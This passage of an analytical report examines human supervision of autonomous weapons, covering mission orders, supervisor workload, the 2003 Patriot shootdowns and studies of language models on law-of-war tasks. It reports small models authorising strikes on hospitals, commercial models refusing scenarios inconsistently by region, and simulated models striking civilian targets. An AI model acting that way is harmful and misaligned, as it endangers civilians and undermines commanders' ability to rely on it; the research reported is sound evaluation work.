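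The risk threshold applies to each missile, so the risk over the whole patrol is higher. If the drones fire all eight missiles, each at a 1 in 100 chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 8 percent. This assumes the errors are independent and the drones estimate their accuracy correctly. A risk of 1 in 13 may be too high for a commander who is comfortable with 1 in 100. Limiting the patrol to three missiles would lower the risk to about 3 percent, but the drones would stop fewer tanks.

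Some gaps remain. A tank crew may try to surrender, for instance, and these drones have no means of recognizing it.

### Judgment exercised before launch

Writing such an order takes judgment, and some writers argue that judgment is most useful at this stage. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that a human who only approves the final strike steps in too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human only a narrow choice. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would therefore build the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

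Their model sorts a machine's behavior by how quickly it changes. The mission's purpose and the policy limits change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. A weighting function preserves the slow elements and strengthens or dampens the fast ones, depending on the risk and the circumstances. On the patrol, the ban on attacks near buildings would hold all night, while the drones' flight paths could change by the second. Annett and Giordano do not show how to turn an order into weights, and they report no test. *Losing the Loop*, from the same university's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), warns that risk rises when human engagement weakens. It proposes the same model with mandatory human-in-the-loop checks, so even this version keeps people involved during the operation.

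Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, begins with the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They risk letting an attacker through or killing innocent people, and reducing one risk increases the other. Santoro wants doctrine, rules of engagement and accountable leaders to set the balance in advance, because individual operators under pressure will set it inconsistently.

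Santoro disputes the usual reply that only someone on the spot can read the context, arguing that a model can in principle use any cues regular enough to guide a person. If the situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a single person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better.

This answer depends on Santoro's condition that the operator has no more information than the system. A supervisor who has just heard on the radio that a white van is collecting the wounded does have more. When the supervisor has no such information, the argument is fairly strong. Santoro also has operators watch during the mission for signs that the system as a whole is failing. On the patrol, an operator might notice that the drones have reported ten tanks where intelligence expected two, and suspend the mission without reviewing any individual attack.

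Wood goes furthest, arguing that people can meaningfully control a weapon by narrowing what it can do, even if nobody supervises it after launch. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Its users can send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their tractors. They can require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, and upload markings that it must not strike. If they understand the weapon well enough to predict its behavior, it extends their will, much as a thermostat does when it keeps an office at the temperature someone chose.

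On this view, a human in the loop can have less control than a human who planned the mission well and then let the system carry it out. An analyst who approves whatever targets the software recommends has handed the judgment to the software, even though no strike happens without the analyst's approval. Wood calls this "will-offloading".

Wood assumes users who act in good faith and know their weapon, asks for narrow limits on when and where it operates, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The argument removes one objection to unsupervised weapons, but Wood does not claim that anyone should use them. Within those bounds the argument is persuasive, because we already accept that gunners control artillery shells they cannot call back.

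The drawback of Wood's account is that it sets a low bar for control. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still controls the rifle, but is using it in a criminally negligent way. Control therefore does not make an attack acceptable, and the commander must still show that the precautions were good enough. Article 36 would add that the commander judged a type of attack, not the specific attack that took place. Wood replies that "attack" in international law can mean a larger concerted effort as well as a single strike. The disagreement matters less for a six-hour mission on one road than for a month-long mission across a province.

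### Managing drones from a fighter cockpit

A design from the German Aerospace Center shows what the commander's work could look like. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a display for a fighter pilot who manages several drones, eight in the paper's example. Planning software gathers information and proposes complete plans for all the aircraft. The pilot defines objectives, sets priorities, monitors progress, and chooses between plans or changes them.

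A pilot cannot study every detail of eight drones in flight, so the display arranges the information in five levels. The top level shows the plan's expected success rate. The second shows compliance with the mission's objectives and the level of risk, and the third covers factors such as timing and the danger to the drones. These three levels are always visible, with gray icons for what is going well and yellow or red icons for problems. The pilot can call up the two lower levels, which include details as fine as the state of an engine.

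In one scenario, the drones are about to strike an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The display shows that the current plan will no longer work and offers Plan A and Plan B side by side. A map shows which drone would attack which target under each plan, and a timeline shows when. One plan may be more likely to succeed but lose more drones. The software cannot make that trade-off, because it depends on how much the mission is worth.

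The software may still settle some of it. In another example, the display gives a plan 60 percent for compliance, 80 percent for risk and 40 percent for overall success. Ernst and colleagues explain only that compliance and risk together produce the overall figure. The numbers fit a simple average of the compliance score, 60, and a safety score of 20, which is 100 minus the risk. If the software calculates overall success that way, it gives compliance and safety equal weight before the pilot has expressed any preference. Pilots should be able to set that weight themselves.

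Fighter pilots helped develop the display, but Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with them. Earlier simulator studies of the same design approach found that airline and drone pilots correctly recognized abnormal states. Those studies did not cover the harder task of choosing well between two plans while flying a fighter.

A mission commander can also keep the decision to attack. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes three hypothetical missions in which machines adapt and humans keep authority over lethal force. In one, Ghost Bat drones fly with F-35 fighters against enemy air defenses. When a new threat appears, the drones recommend a different formation. The mission commander lets them handle small maneuvers but decides on any attack. In another, two F-35s lose contact with headquarters, and their pilots decide whether to go ahead. After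 release, the missiles refine their own approach and aim. This arrangement is slower than full delegation but keeps much of the benefit in sensing and maneuver.

### Ambiguous orders and purposes that a machine does not share

Critics object that a commander's intent is too ambiguous for a machine. Statements of intent are short by design, and human subordinates fill the gaps from common training and experience. The order in the evacuation story has such a gap, because its 5 percent limit applies only if the vehicle leaves the planned route. Read literally, the order would have let the vehicle drive slowly along that route and take twice as long without reporting the delay. The fictional vehicle applies the limit to its slowdown anyway, as a sensible soldier would, but a real machine might not.

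Having the machine repeat the order back does little to solve this, since it can repeat the words correctly and still apply them in a way nobody expected. A better check would be to ask what it would do about a blocked track, a slow journey or a casualty whose condition worsens. Devitt's simulations would serve this purpose.

Simulations can miss things too. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant unless someone instructs it otherwise. A quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behavior, makes it favor familiar data when it chooses a beacon to follow, though the soldiers might think it had grown attached to the sergeant. Wording the order carefully would not reveal the quirk. Commanders would have to train with the machine in realistic conditions, as Hepworth and colleagues recommend.

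The other objection is that a machine cannot share its commander's purpose. As AUSA reports, Bunker points out that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice. Wood agrees that machines have no will of their own but sees no problem, because a tool does not need to share its user's purpose. That is a good answer as long as the machine stays within written limits, but a weaker one where the machine is supposed to show initiative, because a subordinate who does not follow an order exactly has to understand the reason for it. The patrol's drones may not attack a tank that turns back from the bridge. The tank could be retreating or looking for another place to cross, and a soldier who cared whether the brigade got away would try to work out which.

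Hepworth and colleagues reply that the machine needs only a functional model of the mission and the intent, within bounds. For weapons, it would be safest to let the drones use initiative only to hold fire, withdraw or ask for instructions when the order seemed not to fit the situation. They could not add a type of target, enlarge the area or extend the time. If they misread the purpose, they would probably miss a tank rather than kill a farmer. The missed tank might still reach the bridge while the brigade was crossing, and Devitt holds that commanders must take responsibility for a machine's inaction as well as its actions.

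## Does a machine that knows more need less supervision?

The order for the bridge patrol was long mainly because the drones knew so little. They could not, for instance, tell a tank from a bulldozer. If they had better sensors and software, the commander could write a shorter order, and a supervisor would have less to check.

Today's machines still leave much of the work to people. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but a strike with one small piloted drone typically takes three to six people. No army has fielded a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find its target and choose how to attack it, although Russia's V2U comes close.

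### Five kinds of knowledge

A machine can come to know more in several ways, and each would take different work off the supervisor. On the patrol, the division might look like this:

| What the machine gains | Example on the patrol | Work it could take over | What it leaves to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensor data | Thermal cameras show people on foot | Watching the whole area at once | Deciding what matters and which sources to trust |
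| Better recognition of objects | Software tells a tank from a bulldozer | Identifying each vehicle | Deciding whether the drones may attack it |
| Understanding of surroundings and civilians | Software predicts that a bus will pass the tank | Checking who is nearby and delaying the shot | Judging how much civilian harm would be excessive |
| A model of the intent and the rules | Software works out whether a retreating tank still threatens the bridge | Checking each attack against the order | Changing the order and settling conflicts between its aims |
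| An estimate of its own uncertainty | A drone reports that it is only 60 percent sure | Choosing which cases to refer to a person | Setting the threshold and catching confident mistakes |

Sensor data alone does the least to reduce a machine's need for supervision. Engineers use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) applies the idea to machines as well as people. A new camera helps a machine only with the first of these three abilities, perceiving.

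Better recognition would replace much of what a supervisor now does with a video feed, but identifying an object does not settle whether the drones may attack it. The crew of a correctly identified tank, for example, may be trying to surrender.

A good model of the commander's intent and the rules would relieve the supervisor of the most work, because the software could instantly check every attack against the order. But someone must first establish that the model matches what the commander meant, and *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a test for this. Military operators would write instructions in their usual wording, including orders to authorize an attack, change a mission or abort it. Testers would then compare the machine's interpretation with the intended meaning, including in situations that an adversary has manipulated. The supervisor would therefore do much of the work in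 the months before the mission instead of during it.

The machine's estimate of its own uncertainty determines how far a supervisor can rely on everything else it knows. If the drones refer only doubtful cases, one person can oversee many drones. But their estimates must be accurate, so of the vehicles they call tanks with 99 percent confidence, 99 in 100 should be tanks. If the drones confidently mistook a bulldozer for a tank, they would not refer it, so the supervisor would not see the most dangerous errors. In a later Air Force briefing with the same title as the 2015 plan, *Autonomous Horizons*, Zacharias lists machines' poor awareness of their own condition and surroundings among the barriers to trusting them.

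### Deciding where the knowledge is

Advocates of delegation argue that decisions belong where the relevant knowledge is. The patrol's drones observe a vehicle directly, while a distant supervisor sees a delayed and compressed picture of it. If the drones also have a good model of the order, asking the supervisor takes time and may add no knowledge.

This reasoning comes from early research on dividing tasks between people and machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and machines to work out what each should do. Machines are better at fast, repetitive work, for example, and people are better at improvising. Later engineers turned the comparison into a rule that each function should go to whichever performs it better. The argument for delegation applies that rule to decisions.

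Fitts and colleagues were more cautious than the rule, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would one day be able to do. They also treated how to divide responsibility between human operators as a separate question from how to divide work between people and machines. Even if a machine is better than any person at identifying tanks, that doesn't settle who should decide to destroy one.

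Morris Viteles, who wrote the foreword to the 1951 study, expected some readers to question the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should do most of the monitoring. If that view is right, keeping a human on the loop instead of delegating to the machine assigns people a task they do poorly.

A recent experiment supports leaving local decisions to the system that has the local view. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tested ten large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in 600 episodes with four drones each. In half of the episodes, the model steered all four drones directly. In the other half, it sent each drone a short written command, which a second AI model turned into movements using that drone's own camera view. Every model without special training for the task succeeded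 more often when it sent commands than when it steered.

Part of the advantage came from speed, since the second model responded quickly and the commander only had to revise the plan. The commander was also an AI model, and the tasks did not involve military rules. The result is good evidence for delegating movement, but little evidence for or against delegating attacks.

### Control that passes back and forth

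In a 2015 plan, the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, which advised the service but did not set policy, proposed *flexible autonomy*, in which control of a task, a subsystem or a whole aircraft passes back and forth between the airman and the machine. The airman might fly manually, ask the software for options, supervise it from on the loop, or leave it alone, and could change the arrangement during the mission.

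The plan expects airmen to delegate more under these conditions:

- They trust the machine at this task in this situation.
- They can verify its performance as it works.
- The risk of harm is low, or they can limit it, for example by restricting the area.
- They need something that only the machine can provide, such as very fast reactions.
- The machine is easy to understand and predict.

More knowledge helps mainly with the first condition. The commander might take back control of the patrol's drones at three in the morning because refugees had started using the road, even if the drones knew as much then as they had at midnight.

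In most cases the plan leaves the choice to the airman, with exceptions for emergencies such as an unconscious pilot or a missile about to hit. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system already works this way. It projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last instant if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control once the wings are level. This decision is unusually easy to hand over because the software needs little information about the mission to infer that the pilot does not want to crash. An attack depends on purposes that the machine may have no information about, and the plan keeps human decisions on the use of force as a basic requirement.

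The U.S. Air Force expected that people would intervene less often as machines improved, but would still sometimes need to. More complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more bugs, and enemies create situations that the designers never considered. Complexity also makes a machine harder to predict. A supervisor may therefore intervene only rarely, but in difficult cases and with a machine that few people fully understand.

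Passing control back and forth also requires the human and the machine to pursue the same goal. Zacharias recounts the crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan. The crew was trying to land while the autopilot was flying a programmed go-around, the maneuver for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose fully upward, and the aircraft stalled. More data about speed or altitude would not have resolved that conflict. Under the 2015 plan, the machine and the airman would exchange their interpretations, predictions and goals as well as their data, which seems necessary for flexible autonomy to be safe.

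### A supervisor who knows less than the machine

When a machine knows more than its supervisor, the supervisor loses the means to judge it. A person watching a clear video can correct a drone that mistakes a bulldozer for a tank. If a better drone identifies tanks by combining faint radar, sound and heat signals, a person watching the video may be unable to tell whether it is right. The supervisor can still refuse an attack but has no good basis for deciding which attacks to refuse.

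The gap is wider when the supervisor also relies on the machine to see the battlefield. According to CSIS, Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians reporting through a chatbot. Such software can give a commander a far better picture than any single source. But if it also proposes the target, a supervisor who checks the proposal on the same map is comparing the software's output with itself.

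A simple calculation in Zacharias's briefing shows how much this matters. Suppose that a human is right 90 percent of the time and a machine 85 percent. If the human works only from what the machine passes on, both must be right for the result to be right:

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77 percent.

The pair then does worse than either would alone. If they assess the world separately, and it is enough for one of them to be right, the result is much better:

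1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.985, or about 98 percent.

The higher figure assumes that their errors are independent and that someone can tell who is right when they disagree. If the supervisor has a veto, a refusal stops the attack. Of 100 attacks that the machine proposes, 15 would be wrong, and an independent supervisor would let only one or two of those through. The supervisor would also block eight or nine of the 85 good attacks. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the mission, but the supervisor is clearly worth having.

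Supervisors therefore need a source of information that does not pass through the machine, such as a separate camera or a radio link to troops nearby, not just a clearer display of the machine's conclusions. According to the 2015 plan, software that criticizes a person's decision afterwards helps more than software that recommends one beforehand, because people lean toward the recommendation even when it is wrong. By the same logic, a supervisor should identify a target before seeing the machine's identification.

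A supervisor who knows much less than the machine can still notice some errors, such as a tank count far above intelligence estimates. Supervisors can catch a fault this way when it affects many decisions, but they would probably miss a single mistaken attack.

Knowing more also does not settle who has authority. An intelligence analyst often knows more about a target than the general who decides whether to attack it. The general decides because the chain of command gives generals that power, and because they must weigh the target against aims the analyst may know nothing about. Likewise, a machine that knows more about a vehicle can identify it more reliably, but that does not give the machine the authority to decide whether to attack it.

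Advocates of a mission commander can accept this, since generals delegate authority all the time. The objection applies only to the idea that the machine's freedom should grow automatically with its knowledge. If an update lets the patrol's drones recognize bulldozers, they should still wait for a reply about the quarry until the commander changes the order.

### Tests of AI models in military tasks

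Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models can follow the rules that a supervisor would otherwise enforce. The models did best when the violation was obvious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a study in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests that openly broke the law of war, such as asking for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 percent. The same work warns that these refusal rates may not hold in long exchanges or when the models act with more autonomy.

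Officers rarely ask for a war crime explicitly. A harder test is whether a model notices the legal problem in an ordinary military task. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found critical gaps.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a course of action. Many scenarios contained a legal constraint, such as a protected site beside a military target. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, which three AI models used to grade the answers.

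The large commercial models kept to the legal constraints in 85 to 92 percent of cases, and large open models, which anyone can download, in 76 to 82 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so in only 31 to 39 percent, and some of them authorized strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link must rely on the computer it carries. Compressing them to save memory made them worse, in one case reducing compliance from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. Even when compressed, they usually missed the five-second limit that Li and colleagues set for a tactical decision.

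Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognize a constraint. Letting five of the models reason at length before answering raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Both results support the premise that a machine that knows more needs less supervision.

Refusals were a poor indicator of how well the models followed the law. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. A commander could not plan missions around refusals like these.

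The small differences between the best models mean little, because all three graders were also among the models under test, and in a trial of 27 cases they disagreed with human experts 7 to 15 percent of the time. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for these grading problems to explain. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. We have no scores from human officers on the same scenarios, so we cannot tell whether a supervisor would have caught the remaining errors.

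However, knowing what a target is may not be enough. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. In each crisis, six copies of one model played different nations for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on military sites, sites with both military and civilian uses, and plainly civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

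At least one nation struck a civilian target in 16.7 percent of runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third of runs with GPT-4o and 66.7 percent of runs with LLaMA-3.1. Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths that each type of strike would cause. The average for strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones.

The menu named each target, so poor recognition cannot explain these strikes. The models were playing national governments rather than controlling weapons under a mission order, so the rates are little evidence of how often an armed drone would do the same. But the results suggest testing what a model does over a whole mission as well as what it can recognize in a single question.

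### False evidence

An enemy can exploit a machine's reliance on data. Li and colleagues tested this by altering the information in their scenarios and scoring each decision from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The best model scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when they removed 40 percent of it, and 0.48 when they instead replaced 40 percent with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources.

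The model therefore did much better with missing information than with false information. When two reports contradicted each other, the models tended to follow one and ignore the other. When much of the information was missing, they often relied on whatever was left, such as a comparison of troop numbers, and did not reliably ask for clarification or act more cautiously. People make similar mistakes, as Ramos's platoon did when several sources agreed on the wrong location. Still, a machine that does not detect a conflict will not refer it to its supervisor.

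A mission order can supply some of the caution the software lacks. The bridge patrol must abort if two drones report conflicting readings, even if the software would otherwise have continued. The rule would not catch a decoy that looks, sounds and reflects radar like a tank, because every drone would report the same thing. A scout who could see that the tank was made of plywood would help more than extra drones with the same sensors, which would add evidence without making it more reliable.

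A machine might also discount true evidence. For example, if the drones had spent months in simulated patrols, their software might treat a real bus as part of another exercise.

### Learning after deployment

Most AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Others keep learning from new data in the field, which could help a weapon adapt when an enemy changes tactics, without its designers having to anticipate every situation. But after learning something new, the weapon may no longer behave as it did when testers approved it.

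In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, the researcher Ayeza Areej points out that a certificate covers a system under particular conditions at one point in time. The certificate loses value as the system changes, and an enemy can influence that change by distorting what the system observes with camouflage, deception or electronic warfare. This danger is still mostly in the future. Areej discusses reports from 2026 of drones in Ukraine that attacked without a link to an operator, but notes that these drones did not learn on the battlefield.

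Suppose the patrol's drones learned from each night's attacks. The enemy could send out decoys that sounded like tanks until the drones learned to ignore the sound, and then send real tanks. The drones might instead learn to accept weaker evidence and start attacking bulldozers. Drones that learned separately might also classify the same vehicle differently. The Air Force's 2015 plan raises this last problem. Airmen who had learned to predict one aircraft could no longer assume that the next would behave the same way.

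Learning can also take a machine outside the limits its designers expected it to work within. In a slide that Zacharias includes, the Defense Science Board calls for machines that can detect when they are operating outside those limits. That would help, but the machine would need a reliable record of the original limits, one that its learning could not alter.

Areej recommends clear limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to intervene or switch them off. On this view, a weapon that has just learned something needs more supervision for a while, even if what it learned is correct, because nobody has yet checked how the new knowledge affects its behavior.

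A simpler solution is to stop the drones from learning during a mission. They could record data at night, and engineers could retrain and test them before the commander sent them out again. According to the 2015 plan, however, a system that no longer learns may become brittle as conditions change. If testing takes a month and the enemy changes its decoys every week, the drones will always be out of date. The commander would then have to choose between tested drones and drones that have learned about the latest decoys.

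## Can a supervisor notice and stop a mistake in time?

Whichever drones the commander sends, some will eventually pick the wrong target. A supervisor with a veto then has to notice the error, work out what is wrong and stop the attack, perhaps within seconds and after hours of nothing happening. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft. The next year Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

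Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at monitoring automation and stepping in when it fails. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

### Why people who only watch react late

The psychologist Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, did much of the early work on this problem. In one experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. They were slow to make decisions without it, and this slowness was associated with low situation awareness. The most likely cause was the shift from active to passive work. People watching a computer plot a course can follow along without having to keep working out where everything is and where it is heading, as they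 would if they plotted it themselves.

Supervisors' attention also fades when nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. Hawley adds that automation often gives operators less to do but more indicators to monitor. When something goes wrong, they notice it later and must rebuild their picture of the situation before they can act. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of how people supervise automation, notes that they may also struggle to find the source of the fault and choose a response. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, although it affects people who are formally on the loop.

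*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in an experiment where 204 students managed simulated air traffic. Half used software that highlighted aircraft on converging paths and left them to decide whether to intervene. The other half used software that resolved the conflicts itself. Each version missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the students then had to catch.

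Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. The groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved, so the extra automation mainly slowed the students down. Professional controllers might do better than students, and a conflict between aircraft develops more slowly than a missile attack. Still, a similar delay would use up most of the 15 seconds that a Patriot operator has for a veto.

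Keeping supervisors busy only partly solves the problem. In the same experiment, students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they reported a higher workload than usual. A supervisor can therefore miss a mistake from having too little to do or too much, and overload becomes a bigger problem as the number of machines grows.

### How many machines one person can manage

The standard estimate uses two quantities that Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the supervisor spends on it when it needs attention:

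Number of machines = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

As an illustration, suppose that a drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the supervisor can attend to six others for 20 seconds each:

(120 ÷ 20) + 1 = 7 drones.

This is a best case, because it assumes that the drones need help one after another, and even then a supervisor with seven drones is busy every second. Suppose instead that the times are random, with each drone running for an average of 120 seconds before it needs help and each round of help taking an average of 20 seconds. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait of about 32 seconds with seven drones and about 6 seconds with three. An ambush would be worse, since it could make every drone need help at once.

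The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between drones. If the supervisor needs five seconds to reorient to each drone, the interaction time rises to 25 seconds and the estimate falls to 5.8, or five whole drones. Barnes and colleagues warn that such figures are useful only when people can schedule their attention, which is often impractical in combat.

Most importantly for a supervisor who must catch errors, the formula assumes that someone knows when a drone needs attention. A drone that is confidently wrong will not signal that it needs attention, so the supervisor also has to check drones that seem to be working, and those checks add to interaction time.

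### Twelve drones in one minute

Time runs out faster when the supervisor has to judge each target. Suppose twelve attack drones arrive within 60 seconds and the supervisor needs 8 seconds to judge each one. Since 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, the supervisor can judge at most seven. What happens to the other five depends on how the supervision is arranged.

| Arrangement | Drones judged individually | Result for the others |
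|---|---|---|
| One operator must approve each shot | At most 7 | At least 5 get through without a shot |
| One operator can veto each shot | At most 7 | The machine fires at 5 or more that nobody has judged |
| Two operators divide the approvals | Up to 12 | None left over, if they divide the work perfectly |
| A commander authorizes fire on the whole raid | None | The machine fires at all 12 within the commander's limits |

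A second operator solves the problem only until the enemy sends more drones. Better displays might shorten each judgment, but one operator would have to make each one in 5 seconds to cover all twelve drones, with no time to deal with anything unusual. Under the veto, at least five of the twelve shots are fired without the operator having time to judge them, though the veto looks safer because it leaves no drone unopposed.

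### Experiments with several vehicles

In experiments, the practical limit for one person has ranged from a handful of vehicles to about a dozen, depending heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six professional drone pilots with fleets of up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site, with the drones, their tasks and any warnings shown at their locations. They could take over one drone while the others carried on by themselves.

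Xu and colleagues measured situation awareness with a standard test that asks operators what is happening in the simulation. The pilots stayed aware with five to ten drones. With more, their workload rose and they began to wait for alerts and react to them. Relying on alerts may be acceptable for an inspection, where the software can raise an alarm when a drone gets too close to a wall. It is a poor way to catch mistakes when the software misidentifies something with high confidence, because that may not trigger an alarm.

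Older work suggests a similar limit. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, in which operators did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new tasks arrived every two minutes or every four. The limit remained even though these operators gave only high-level instructions and never steered a missile.

One person can supervise many more machines if nobody expects them to follow each one. *GURU* (2026), which proposes layers of software for supervising teams of aircraft, cites field trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In those trials, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The trials are good evidence that one person can direct a swarm, but they do not establish that the same person could spot one robot's error.

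The size of a fleet can also change during a mission, as the enemy destroys drones or reinforcements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to report its color. Adding eight or more drones between clips reduced accuracy, while adding or removing two or four had no clear effect.

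The viewers were not trained operators, and real software could report a missing drone automatically. But the task measures how well people keep track of a group, and the result suggests adding drones a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues also reject a universal limit, since the number depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves. A military that wants one person to supervise ten armed drones should therefore test that person on armed drones and include mistakes for them to find.

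### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

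The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.

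The crew that shot down the Tornado jet had about one minute to decide whether to fire. US Central Command concluded that the crew had acted in perceived self-defense and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had a minute, far longer than 15 seconds, but the extra time did not help because all their information agreed with the computer. The Ministry of Defence found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

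Commanders then wanted a second check before each launch. As Hawley recounts, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

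In *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for the television station CBS 11, Riggs (2004) used unnamed sources to describe what the crew could see. Their screen showed a missile launched from inside Iraq that would land on their position, and several batteries were tracking it. They could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft. But only seconds remained before the predicted impact, and the interceptors were fired before anyone checked.

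The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official account. In Central Command's version, two batteries and the command center all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the center ordered the launch. Each unit's mistaken report made the others more confident. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so it is nearly impossible to establish which version is right.

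Riggs also describes two occasions when crews did stop the system. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 in White's formation as an enemy missile. That crew had more time, examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missiles on their screen at once, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. If these accounts are accurate, supervisors could catch the Patriot's mistakes when they had enough time or a reason to doubt the display.

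The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged. With up to 60 batteries in operation, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

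### When waiting for approval costs lives

Air defenders reply that close control can also kill people. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of use. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the coalition never learned what harm the rule might have done.

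Ukraine cannot count on such luck. Its Octopus interceptor drone is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack can cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under preset rules. It gives no casualty figures, but the reasoning is sound. In the illustrative raid above, requiring approval lets at least five drones through, however careful the operator is.

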